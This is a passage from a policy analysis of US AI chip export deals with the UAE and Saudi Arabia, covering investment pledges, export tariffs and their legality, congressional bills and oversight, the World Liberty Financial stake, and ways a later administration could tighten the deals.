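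But the sovereign funds' own spending also falls far short of the pledges, even though measuring it avoids the 10 per cent threshold and the problem of intermediate countries. Worldwide, the three Abu Dhabi funds in the table spent 40 per cent of the UAE's yearly average. Money from other Emirati state companies would add to that, and investment could speed up later in the decade. Still, the pledges are best read as ambitions that both governments had reasons to make sound large. The war with Iran has since given the Gulf states other uses for their money.

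### The reported link between licences and investment

A smaller promise may matter more in practice. Under the May 2025 accord, as NDTV describes it, the UAE is to match the value of the chips it receives with investment in the United States. In October 2025 BIS licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies operating in the UAE, including Oracle. An American official said the UAE had first made concrete plans to invest a reciprocal amount, but would not give the value of the licences or the investment. The timing of further licences was to depend partly on how those plans progressed.

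This match would produce far less than $1.4 trillion. On the rough assumption that a chip and its share of the server cost about $50,000, the reported ceiling of 500,000 chips a year would be worth $25 billion. Ten years of matching would come to $250 billion, less than a fifth of the pledge. The Emirati funds could plausibly invest that much, but not the full pledge.

No public document makes the Emirati investment match enforceable. The May 2025 press releases mention Emirati investment only in general terms, and the licence conditions that Pietsch reported in November do not mention investment. An unpublished text may include a matching formula, but that formula might not be binding.

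In 2025, chflows of chips and investment were instead linked through licensing, since BIS could delay the next batch of chips until the UAE invested. The UAE could also hold back investment until chips arrived. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), Commerce reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfill its pledges. This enforcement is fairly strong while every shipment needs permission, but it depends on officials continuing to care about the investment.

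The United States gave up most of this leverage over the UAE with the July 2026 rule, because approved recipients no longer have to wait in that queue. The remaining leverage is G42's April 2027 deadline to become an American company. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Such a sale would give Washington more oversight of the company, but money would flow from the United States to Abu Dhabi, the opposite direction from the pledge. Washington keeps its leverage over Saudi Arabia because Humain still needs a licence for each new batch of chips.

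### From a share of sales to a tariff

In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from Chinese sales of the H20, a chip it had weakened to meet earlier export limits. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar product. Trump said he had first asked for 20 per cent. The arrangement began as little more than an understanding, since Nvidia told investors later that month that the government had not published a regulation setting up the payment.

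On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, if the government received 25 per cent. This time the administration found a two-part legal mechanism, which took effect on 15 January 2026.

*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) sets out the first. BIS used to presume that it would deny licences to export such chips to China, and it now considers applications case by case. The exporter must certify, among other things, that American customers will not face delays and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test samples from each shipment. BIS's summary of the conditions does not include a payment.

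The second part is a 25 per cent tariff on imports of a narrow group of chips, which Trump imposed in his proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The tariff exempts chips for American data centres, start-ups, research, repairs, consumer products, industry and public bodies. The law firm White & Case explains in *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) how the two parts fit together. The H200 is made outside the United States and must enter the country for testing before it can legally go to China. Because it is not staying for an exempt use, the importer owes the tariff and gets no refund when the chip leaves, although American customs law often allows refunds for re-exported goods.

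The tariff is therefore an actual obligation, with a rate, a payer and an agency that collects the money. It applies to the chip's value at import, which may differ from what the Chinese customer pays, so it is not quite the cut of sales that Trump announced.

### The legal challenge

Congress banned fees for export licences in the Export Control Reform Act, the same law that gives BIS its power over chips. Under the U.S. Code (2023), "No fee may be charged in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of an application. The 15 per cent revenue share on the H20 looks like a violation, since Nvidia agreed to it as part of getting its licences.

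The government could argue that the fee ban covers only the cost of handling an application, not a share of later sales. But that reading would let BIS charge billions of dollars to approve an application that it couldn't charge $100 to read, which Congress can hardly have intended. The ban is also clear and mandatory, and courts can still enforce limits of that kind in export cases.

The second objection comes from the Constitution, which provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), a unanimous Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports. The government called it a user fee, but the amount depended on the value of the cargo rather than the cost of serving the ship. A percentage of chip revenue has the same problem because it depends on the value of the chips sold. A company's agreement to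 pay may not make the charge constitutional if the government requires payment for permission to export.

The administration did not fully defend the H20 arrangement when it announced it. The White House press secretary said in August 2025 that the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and the mechanics. The administration's best constitutional argument was probably that a chip shipped directly from a factory in Taiwan to a customer in China never leaves an American state, so the ban on export taxes may not apply to it.

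For the H200, the proclamation is in effect the government's answer. BIS charges no fee for the licence, and the tariff is due when the chip enters the country, not when it leaves. The proclamation rests on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The Supreme Court read that section broadly in *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), upholding fees that the president had placed on oil imports.

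The tariff is arguably an export tax in disguise. The H200s enter the United States only because BIS requires them to be tested there, and the exemptions cover most reasons for keeping them in the country. The proclamation's justification is that importing these chips threatens national security when they don't help build up the American technology industry. This seems odd when the government itself requires the chips to enter the country on their way to China. Routing them through the United States also weakens the geographical argument, because they now leave from an American state.

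The tariff seems safe from the fee ban, or at least much safer than the 15 per cent payment was. The constitutional question is closer and would depend on how much weight a court gave to the charge's effect rather than its form. A court may never have to decide. Nvidia has the clearest right to sue, but it wants the sales and depends on the same government for its next licence. A competitor or a member of Congress would struggle to show that the payment had injured them.

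Matching investment from the UAE avoids most of these problems. The investor keeps what it buys, and the Treasury receives nothing that looks like a fee or a tax. This makes the deal harder to challenge in court, but it also leaves the government with no debt to collect.

### Whether the money makes the deals last

Gulf investment could protect the deals politically by giving American companies, workers and state governments a reason to oppose a president who wants to cancel them. A governor whose state has a data centre built with Emirati money would probably want to stay on good terms with Abu Dhabi, particularly if a second phase depended on it. Just Security argues that the United States got little in return for the July 2026 rule, and that the decision may be vulnerable if the leadership in Washington changes. Visible benefits from the investment would answer the first criticism.

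The strength of this support will depend on what the money buys. Of the $232.2 billion in new foreign direct investment in 2025, $218.4 billion went to buying existing companies and only $13.8 billion to starting or expanding businesses, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. If Gulf investors follow that pattern, they will create few workplaces that would not exist without the deals. The PIF's largest purchase of 2025 was Electronic Arts, an existing company whose employees have no obvious interest in whether Humain gets more chips.

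The threat to take the money elsewhere may also be weak. Gulf sovereign funds mostly do not act as direct instruments of foreign policy, according to SWP, a German institute for international affairs. If they choose American assets for the returns, they have reason to keep those assets even after a quarrel over chips, and a data centre in Texas can't be moved. Future investment gives the funds more influence, because they can put it in other countries. MGX, for example, recently added to its investment in a Paris data centre that will serve the French AI company Mistral.

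The stronger American interest in keeping the deals probably comes from the exports. Nvidia earns money on each chip, and Oracle and other American companies have customers to serve from Abu Dhabi. These companies would lose business if a later president stopped the shipments, whether or not the UAE had invested in the United States.

Once chips have a price, though, each president can ask whether it is high enough. NDTV reports that some Trump officials already thought in 2025 that the United States had received too little for raising the planned Emirati quota, especially on matters related to China. The administration has changed its prices several times, so a successor who demanded new terms would be continuing an established practice. The government's share of chip sales to China rose from 15 to 25 per cent in four months, though for a better chip, and the Saudi pledge grew by about two-thirds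 in ten months after Trump asked for more. The UAE then gained much freer access in July 2026 without announcing a larger pledge.

The size of the pledges would help that successor. To meet its pledge at an even pace, the UAE would need to have invested more than $500 billion by January 2029. Judging by the 2025 figures, it will be far behind, and a new president could cite the shortfall without having to prove that any chips had reached China. The UAE could truthfully reply that it never agreed to a schedule, but that would not oblige BIS to keep the current rules.

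The H200 tariff also gives a later president a way to charge for Gulf chips. It does not currently apply to the Gulf firms' GB300s, which are too powerful for its performance ranges and can be shipped from Asia to the Gulf without entering the United States. A new proclamation could widen the ranges, and BIS could extend its US testing requirement to Gulf shipments. Such a change would invite the same constitutional challenge, but the Commerce investigation behind the tariff already covers semiconductors generally.

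For these reasons the money probably makes outright cancellation less likely and a change of terms more likely. New terms could still be expensive. At the rough price above, a 25 per cent charge on 500,000 chips would add more than $6 billion a year to the cost of the Emirati projects.

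## Congressional objections and proposals to review chip exports

On 19 May 2025, four days after Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus, eight Democratic senators, including Elizabeth Warren and Chuck Schumer, asked the secretaries of state and commerce to reconsider the Gulf deals. Their letter (Senate Democrats, 2025) raised most of the objections that members of Congress have made since, which concern China, American jobs and customers, human rights, and money for the president's family. Congress has found it easier to object than to intervene because it has no vote on chip licences. The bills that have come closest to passing would mostly restrict sales to China and leave the Gulf deals in place.

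### Chips reaching China

Members of both parties worry that China could end up using chips sold to the Gulf. The eight senators wrote that Saudi Arabia and the UAE had worked with the Chinese company Huawei, held joint exercises with the Chinese military and built ties with its universities. Republicans had made a similar complaint in July 2024, when Michael McCaul and John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committees on foreign affairs and on competition with China, wrote to the Biden White House about Microsoft's partnership with G42.

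Congressional objections cover rented computing time as well as smuggled hardware. Sen. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, objected in a May 2025 statement to chips going to China or to anyone "who would grant remote access to China" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2025).

The administration's replies have mostly addressed smuggling. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said at Davos in January 2026 that modern AI computers are "giant mainframes" and easy to inspect, unlike diamonds in a suitcase (Combs, 2026, *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser*). In March he called the fears about the UAE "bogus" and argued that Iran would not be bombing the country's data centres if they were serving China. *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who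 had said that chip smuggling "probably gets more airtime than it should" because the racks weigh tonnes.

The weight of servers does not seem to be much of an obstacle to smuggling them, though. The week before Sacks's March remarks, the Justice Department indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people, alleging that they had sent "massive quantities of servers" with controlled American technology to China. No court has tested those allegations yet.

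Sacks has a better case for the Abu Dhabi campus, because inspectors can count racks at a few enormous sites much more easily than they can trace servers sold through a chain of dealers. But an inspector who finds every chip in place still does not know who is renting them. Finding out requires checking customers and their identities, and the July 2026 rule appears to have ended the reporting conditions on G42's licence. The Iranian attacks do not show who was renting the chips either, because Iran had reason to hit American-linked data centres whoever their customers were.

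### Data centres abroad and customers at home

The eight senators also argued that the deals would encourage companies to move data centres to whichever country paid the most. Sacks answered at Davos that the Gulf campus would take some pressure off the American electricity supply. The administration was encouraging companies to build their own power plants at home while allies built data centres too. He measured success by market share, and said the United States would have won the AI race if the world used American chips and models in five years.

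That measure leaves out the senators' point about location. Sacks would count a Microsoft data centre in Abu Dhabi as an American success, but it would still be within range of Iranian missiles and subject to Emirati law. Building in the Gulf adds to total capacity if American companies have chips but not enough electricity at home, but it takes chips away from American sites if chips are what is scarce.

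In 2025 the senators thought chips were the bottleneck. They wrote that Nvidia had sold out of its Blackwell processors until the end of the year and that even OpenAI could not get enough. Warner warned that the volume offered to the Gulf would deprive American developers of chips. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had the same concern about sales to China and wrote a bill, the GAIN AI Act, to give American buyers priority.

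Nvidia called the proposal unnecessary interference in the market, and some officials said the Commerce Department already had the powers it needed, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*. The administration later accepted part of the argument for the proposal by requiring H200 exporters to certify that sales to China would not delay American orders. No equivalent condition is known for sales to the Gulf, and G42's purchases are no longer capped.

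### Human rights and secrecy

The May 2025 letter called for "important guardrails on human rights" in any Gulf deal and warned that large AI systems could greatly expand mass surveillance. Other members of Congress have raised the UAE's part in the war in Sudan. In May, two House Democrats, Gregory Meeks and Sara Jacobs, introduced resolutions to block arms sales to the UAE, of which the State Department had approved $1.4 billion.

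The administration has said much less about this objection than about China. The Commerce Department's announcements cover diversion and customer checks but make no public promise about how the Gulf governments may use AI on their own people. The July 2026 rule made the concern more pressing by approving the UAE's government agencies and armed forces as recipients. BIS can still enforce its general rules on prohibited end uses, but these permit a lot of surveillance that a government's critics would consider abusive.

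Critics have complained about secrecy from the start. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* observed after the 2025 trip that the administration had not disclosed crucial details and may not have decided them. Commerce has since published some licence quantities and the July rule, but it has not published the governments' full commitments or the security conditions on the licences.

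Sacks responded to doubts about security by saying that "detailed security agreements" and a policy of "trust but verify" would protect the chips. There are decent reasons to keep parts of such agreements secret, since a published inspection schedule would help smugglers. But Congress could read a confidential version, and without one it has to rely on Sacks's assurance that the agreements address its concerns.

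### The Emirati stake in World Liberty Financial

On 31 January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that representatives of Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed had secretly signed a $500 million deal to buy 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial four days before Trump's inauguration. Trump, his sons and the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy, founded the cryptocurrency company. Tahnoun, the UAE's national security adviser, controls G42 and also brought the Emirati investment pledge to the White House (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

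House Oversight Democrats (2026) and colleagues on other committees wrote in a February letter that, of a first payment of $250 million, about $187 million went to Trump family entities and $31 million to entities linked to Witkoff. Two G42 executives took seats on World Liberty's five-member board, alongside Eric Trump and Witkoff's son Zach. MGX, the Abu Dhabi investment company that BIS now intends to treat favourably, separately used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance.

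The 15 signers asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to find out whether the stake had influenced the chip licences. They wanted to know whether the White House or Commerce had made the decision, whether any agency had objected and whether BIS had followed its usual procedure. In their letter, they wrongly treated the 500,000 chips reported from the May 2025 negotiations as an approved export.

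In June the senior Democrats on five Senate committees asked the Republican chairmen to hold hearings. Their letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), called for officials to explain under oath what they knew about the payments and when. Senate Foreign Relations Democrats have called the arrangement a "pay-to-play scheme" and linked it to an older worry that American technology could reach China through the UAE.

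White House spokeswoman Anna Kelly replied that Trump's businesses are in a trust managed by his children and that the chip decision had no link to World Liberty, according to *US Senate Democrats Demand Hearings on $500mn Trump Family Crypto Deal*. The trust is a weak answer because, although it may keep Trump out of the management, his family still profits, and one of those children sat on the board with G42's executives. The denial of a link is harder to assess. The payment came before the chip deal, but the administration was easing exports to other buyers too, and Humain received the same allowance as G42 on the same day, so Trump may well have approved the Emirati sales without the payment. Only internal records or sworn testimony could show whether he approved them because of it.

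### The bills before Congress

Supporters of chip controls have tried to attach their bills to the defence authorisation act, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. A president who objects to one provision can veto it only by vetoing the whole act.

The GAIN AI Act came close to becoming law in 2025. It would have required chipmakers to fill American orders before exporting to countries under US arms embargoes, including China. The Senate included it in its version of the defence bill, which passed 77 to 20 that October. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the proposal. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), it also contained licence exemptions for "trusted" entities, which could have helped the large cloud companies build abroad.

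Sacks led the opposition, and the White House's congressional liaison office joined him. Officials called House leaders, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise, to ask them to oppose the bill. Negotiators left the bill out of the final act, and Transport Topics' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight* described its omission as a major win for Nvidia.

On 4 December 2025 three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a stricter bill. The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would order the commerce secretary to deny every licence to export advanced data-centre chips to a foreign adversary country, or to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is there. It would write the performance limits into law, so BIS could not avoid the ban by redefining an advanced chip. After 30 months the secretary could change those limits, but only with the approval of an interagency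 committee and after briefing Congress. The H200 is well above the limits. Four days after the bill's introduction, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China.

That decision strengthened the push for the AI OVERWATCH Act, from Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. His committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026) describes a review modelled on the one for arms sales and a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China for at least two years. Congress would have 30 days to consider a proposed licence for China or another adversary before the export could go ahead.

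Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to address smuggling. As introduced, the bill would require advanced chips to have location verification before export, and require exporters to report suspected diversion to BIS. Nvidia has argued against building remote controls or "kill switches" into chips, though it has developed optional software that can help data centres confirm where their chips are. The bill matters most for the Gulf because it covers exports to friendly countries. It would make onward shipment easier to detect, but it would not identify customers who rent the chips remotely. The House passed a separate bill on that problem, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026.

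Support for new controls grew in autumn 2026. Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim pressed Trump over his dealings with China when he met Xi Jinping in September, as Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported. In November, allegations involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang led senior members of both parties to demand tighter limits on sales to China, according to IANS's *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs* (2026). Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described a growing bipartisan reaction against Nvidia.

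By 4 December, leaders of both chambers had agreed to include three bills in the final defence act. The Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah's *الكونجرس يخطو نحو تشديد قيود مبيعات رقائق الذكاء الاصطناعي للصين* lists them as the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, which targets sales of chipmaking equipment to China by companies such as the Dutch firm ASML. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last person whose consent the leaders needed. Both chambers still have to pass the defence act, and Trump has to sign it or Congress has to override his veto.

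| Bill | Main effect | Direct effect on Gulf buyers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Congressional review of chip licences for China and other adversaries; temporary Blackwell ban for China | Little or none | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence act |
| Chip Security Act | Location checks on exported chips and reports of diversion | Yes, because it covers friendly countries too | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence act |
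| MATCH Act | Tighter limits on chipmaking equipment for China | None | Leaders agreed to add it to the defence act |
| GAIN AI Act | American buyers before those in arms-embargoed countries | None directly; possible exemptions for trusted cloud companies | Left out of the 2025 defence act; not among the three additions |
| SAFE Chips Act | Mandatory denial of advanced chip licences for adversaries | None, unless the buyer has an adversary parent | Introduced and sent to Senate Banking; not among the three additions |
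| Remote Access Security Act | Export controls on renting advanced chips remotely | Possible limits on some cloud customers | Passed by the House; not among the three additions |

Trump vetoed a defence act in December 2020 over several unrelated provisions. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. If the three chip bills are left out of this year's defence act, their supporters will have to start again, because unfinished bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

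The Democrats' letters of objection focus on the UAE, but the bills with enough Republican support focus on China. A senator who wants to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China may accept selling them to the UAE, particularly after the UAE helped the United States in the war with Iran.

### How Congress reviews arms sales

The AI OVERWATCH Act is modeled on the Arms Export Control Act, which the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024) explains. The State Department usually tells the two foreign policy committees about a major arms sale 20 to 40 days before it gives formal notice. A member can then place a hold on the sale. The hold has no legal force, but the department generally waits until it has addressed the member's concerns.

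Formal notice starts a legal waiting period. For most countries, including the Gulf states, it lasts 30 calendar days and continues during congressional recesses. For NATO members and five other close partners, it lasts 15 days. The law applies to sales of major defence equipment worth at least $14 million and other defence articles or services worth at least $50 million, with higher thresholds for these close partners.

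During that period, Congress can pass a joint resolution of disapproval, which both chambers must approve and the president can veto. The Senate has special rules to stop its leaders from blocking a vote on one. If the Foreign Relations Committee has not reported the resolution within ten days, a supporter can ask the full Senate to take it from the committee. Debate on the resolution itself cannot exceed ten hours, so opponents can't filibuster it. The House has no similar way to bypass its committee, which gives the majority party much more control.

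A president can skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency and giving Congress a detailed justification. Congress can still block the sale by passing an ordinary law at any point before delivery. However, cancelling a signed contract might cost the government money and would damage relations with the buyer.

If the $50 million threshold applied to chips, it would cover nearly every large Gulf purchase, since 1,000 chips at roughly $50,000 each would reach it. Congress would learn the buyer, quantity and justification in advance, which would address much of the complaint about secrecy even if Congress never blocked a sale.

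But a review triggered by a licence application would not currently cover G42, because the July 2026 rule lets it import chips without a licence. To cover the UAE, Congress would have to require notice of large unlicensed shipments or of changes to the export rules. Otherwise BIS could avoid the review by adding more buyers to an approved list.

### The votes needed to beat a veto

A law from the 1970s once let Congress block an arms sale more easily, by a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each chamber but does not go to the president. The Supreme Court ended this kind of arrangement in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). The House had cancelled the government's decision to let Jagdish Rai Chadha stay in the country, under an immigration law that let either chamber do so alone. The Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure in both chambers and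 presenting it to the president.

In 1986 Congress therefore replaced the concurrent resolution in the arms export law with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. At full attendance, passing the resolution takes a simple majority of 218 representatives and 51 senators, but overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. A president can therefore save a sale with the support of only 34 senators or 146 representatives.

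Ronald Reagan's 1981 sale of AWACS radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia shows the difference. Under the old rule, majorities in both chambers could block a sale. The House voted against this one by 301 to 111, but the Senate rejected the resolution by 52 to 48 after Reagan made written promises about how the Saudis would use the aircraft. His Senate opponents were three votes short of a majority. Under the current rule, they would have been 19 short of the 67 needed to override his veto, so Reagan would have had much less reason to bargain. Congress later passed a law requiring him to certify, before delivery, that his promises had been met.

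Congress came closest to blocking a sale under the new rule in 1986, when Reagan proposed selling missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted to block the sale by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62. Reagan vetoed the resolution but removed the Stinger missiles, the most controversial part of the package. The Senate then voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the two-thirds needed, and the rest of the sale went ahead.

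Congress came less close to blocking Trump's first-term arms sales to the Gulf. In May 2019 his secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, declared an emergency to push through 22 transfers to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Jordan without the usual wait. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, the House passed three of them, and Trump vetoed those three in July. The Senate's override votes failed 45 to 40, 45 to 39 and 46 to 41. With so many senators absent, an override needed only 56 to 58 votes, but each attempt fell at least 11 short.

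The Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* counts 274 concurrent and joint resolutions of disapproval of arms sales since 1974. Congress has never stopped an arms sale with a joint resolution, although its opposition has changed the contents and timing of several. That record suggests congressional review of chip exports would be more likely to win conditions, such as stricter customer checks, than to stop a deal the president strongly supported.

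Under *Chadha*, Congress still has a stronger option, which is to ban a class of exports by law and require another law for any exception. The president would then need majorities in Congress to allow a sale, and opponents would no longer need two-thirds to block it. The SAFE Chips Act works roughly this way for China. But Congress would first have to get the ban past the president's veto, and nobody has gathered the votes for a similar ban on exports to the Gulf.

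### The longer wait for nuclear agreements

The review of civil nuclear cooperation agreements offers another model, one familiar to both Gulf states. Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, the president must send Congress the proposed agreement and an assessment of its effects on the spread of nuclear weapons. Congress then has 90 days of "continuous session" to review it, in stages of 30 and 60 days. Days during longer recesses do not count, so the review can take many months, compared with a fixed 30 calendar days for most arms sales.

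An agreement that contains all the safeguards required by the Act can take effect after the waiting period unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. If the president wants to exempt the partner from one of those safeguards, Congress has to pass a law approving the agreement. The president therefore has a good reason to accept the standard terms. The UAE went through this process for its 2009 nuclear agreement, which is still in force.

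A chip law could copy this two-track approach. Congress might list the required protections, such as location checks, limits on Chinese customers and regular inspections, and let a deal that contains them proceed after a waiting period. A deal without them would need a vote of approval. Congress would also have to examine each agreement as a whole, including both sides' promises, which suits the Gulf frameworks better than a separate dispute over every shipment.

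The delay would be a serious drawback for chips, though. A reactor takes years to build and runs for decades, but Nvidia releases a new generation of chips roughly every year. If BIS had to wait 90 session days for each sale, a buyer could get permission to buy chips it no longer wanted. Congress could avoid most of that problem by reviewing the framework once and leaving BIS to license individual shipments under it.

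### What changes in January 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections on 3 November 2026. They flipped seven Senate seats to reach at least 54, and the Associated Press estimates that they will have about 255 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). The new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

These majorities are comfortably large enough to hold hearings but well short of what Democrats would need to override a veto. Even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 35 House Republicans and as many as 13 Republican senators. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reported that Trump promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if he lost Congress, though he added that the two sides would probably make deals eventually. Democrats would also need about six Republican senators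 to reach the 60 votes required to overcome a filibuster on most ordinary bills.

The main change in the House is that Democrats can compel people to answer. In the minority they could write letters and ask for investigations, but the majority controls committee agendas and, in practice, subpoenas. Robert Garcia, who signed the February letter about World Liberty, expects to chair the Oversight Committee. On 18 November, House Oversight Democrats (2026) told Eric Trump to preserve his records on the company and said they would continue the investigation in the new Congress. Meeks, another signer, is in line to chair Foreign Affairs, which has jurisdiction over export controls and could write its own bill on Gulf chips.

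In the Senate, Warren is in line to chair the Banking Committee, which oversees BIS. She could schedule a vote on the SAFE Chips Act, which went to that committee in 2025, and call Commerce officials to explain the licences. Richard Blumenthal and Ron Wyden, who also signed the June request for hearings, are also likely to chair committees. The two other signers, Gary Peters and Dick Durbin, did not seek re-election. The majority can also hold up nominations, so a future nominee to run Commerce or BIS might have to promise more disclosure to win confirmation.

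The committees may get licence records faster than the family's financial records. The export control law entitles the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction to request licensing information that BIS keeps from the public. A subpoena for the president's private papers is harder to enforce. In *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court told judges to weigh such demands carefully because they involve a conflict between Congress and the president. That dispute began with a House subpoena in April 2019 and ended in a settlement in September 2022, after Trump had left office. Witnesses in Abu Dhabi are largely beyond the reach of a congressional subpoena.

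Hearings can't revoke a licence, but they could change what companies and Republicans are willing to defend. Evidence that BIS ignored its own experts, for example, would hurt the deals more than another argument over the size of the Emirati pledge. If the records instead showed an ordinary interagency review, the administration could answer the World Liberty allegations much better than it has so far.

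Congress has more direct power over spending. The annual bill that funds the Commerce Department could forbid BIS to use its budget to approve certain exports. Such a condition would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. But a veto would also cut off money that he wants, which gives Democrats more room to bargain than they would have over a separate chip bill. The condition would normally expire with the funding, so Democrats would have to get it passed again each year.

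The form of the Gulf deals determines how well this would work. A ban on processing new licences could stop Humain's next purchase but not shipments to approved recipients in the UAE. To restrict shipments to G42, Congress would have to deny funding to extend its approval beyond 6 April 2027, little more than three months after the new members take their seats, or write a condition that suspended the July rule itself. The simplest spending condition would therefore affect Humain, the Saudi company, before G42, the Emirati company that most of the objections are about.

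## What a later administration could reverse

The next president, who takes office on 20 January 2029, will be able to tighten the chip deals without Congress. By then the Gulf data centres should contain many American chips, which would be hard to take back. But the data centres will also need new chips every year, and a reversal would affect those first.

### Five ways to tighten a deal

The mildest method is to process licences more slowly. BIS can send an application back with questions or ask the buyer's government for assurances, without announcing a change of policy. This delays chips on order but doesn't affect those already installed. Trump's officials seem to have done this to the UAE already. Six months passed between the Abu Dhabi announcement and G42's first known licence, while Commerce was reportedly pressing the Emiratis to invest. Delay would hurt Humain more than G42 today,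 because approved recipients in the UAE don't need licences.

A new president could also let shipments continue on new conditions, such as a yearly cap, location checks or a duty to name large customers. BIS can write these conditions into licences for new chips, and a buyer that needs the next batch may have to accept the conditions for its old chips too. BIS can also regulate the use of installed chips directly. Its November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, requires a licence when a foreign data centre provides a large amount of computing power to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The requirement applies even if the data centre takes on these customers long after its chips arrive.

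The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the export rules' measure of chip power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so a customer would need roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Even though this rule concerns chips that have already arrived, the threatened penalty is the loss of later ones.

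G42's licence-free status does not exempt it from this requirement, because approved recipients are still subject to controls on forbidden end uses. The requirement partly replaces the reporting conditions that apparently ceased to apply to G42 in July. It also narrows BIS's position, held since 2009, that renting out computing power is not an export, and Gulf investors who relied on that position had no say in the change. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that BIS had reaffirmed the position in 2014.

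If BIS instead refused new licences, Humain could keep its installed chips and import whatever remained on its existing licences, but it could not import more. The same limit would apply to American cloud companies in Saudi Arabia unless BIS exempted them.

Revocation goes further by cancelling permission a buyer already has, even for chips on order or in transit. For the UAE, BIS could remove G42 and Core42 from the approved list without changing the rest of the July rule. The Emirati armed forces would keep their easier access to military goods, and the eight American companies would keep their chip approvals, which have no expiry date. But some American-run sites, such as a data centre that Oracle operates for G42, might still stop receiving chips if G42 counted as the final recipient or an end user.

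The broadest way to reverse a deal is to issue a new general rule. The November 2026 rule, which also restricted remote access, imposed a licence requirement on advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers high-risk for diversion. It took effect on the day it was published, with a conditional 30-day allowance for shipments already under way. But it exempts chips for companies with American headquarters if the exporter files reports. A later administration could end the UAE's special treatment just as quickly, and might well include a similar exemption.

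| Method | Chips already delivered | Chips on order | Software support | US-run data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower licensing | Keep running | Arrive late | Usually continues | Delayed only where they need licences |
| New conditions | BIS can restrict customers or require reports | Ship if the buyer accepts | May depend on compliance | Often lighter terms, with reporting |
| Refusal of new licences | Keep running | Ship only under existing permission | Usually continues for installed chips | Blocked unless exempt |
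| Revocation | Keep running | Stop, even in transit | Any software under the revoked licence stops | Affected if their own permission, or a necessary partner's, ends |
| New general rule | BIS can restrict use and servicing | Stop unless the rule exempts them | BIS can require licences for updates and repairs | Depends on the exemption for US companies |

Software support is harder to cut off than chip deliveries. The export rules cover some software and technical information for AI chips, but updates that anyone can download are difficult to withhold from one buyer. American staff are easier to withdraw. In October 2022 the Biden administration barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and American toolmakers pulled engineers out of Chinese factories within days. A similar rule for the Gulf would leave processors running without Nvidia's engineers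 and, over time, with fewer spare parts. BIS could do much the same to one company by adding it to the Entity List, its register of restricted foreign firms. It can also issue a temporary denial order against a company to prevent an imminent violation (eCFR, *§ 764.6 Protective administrative measures*).

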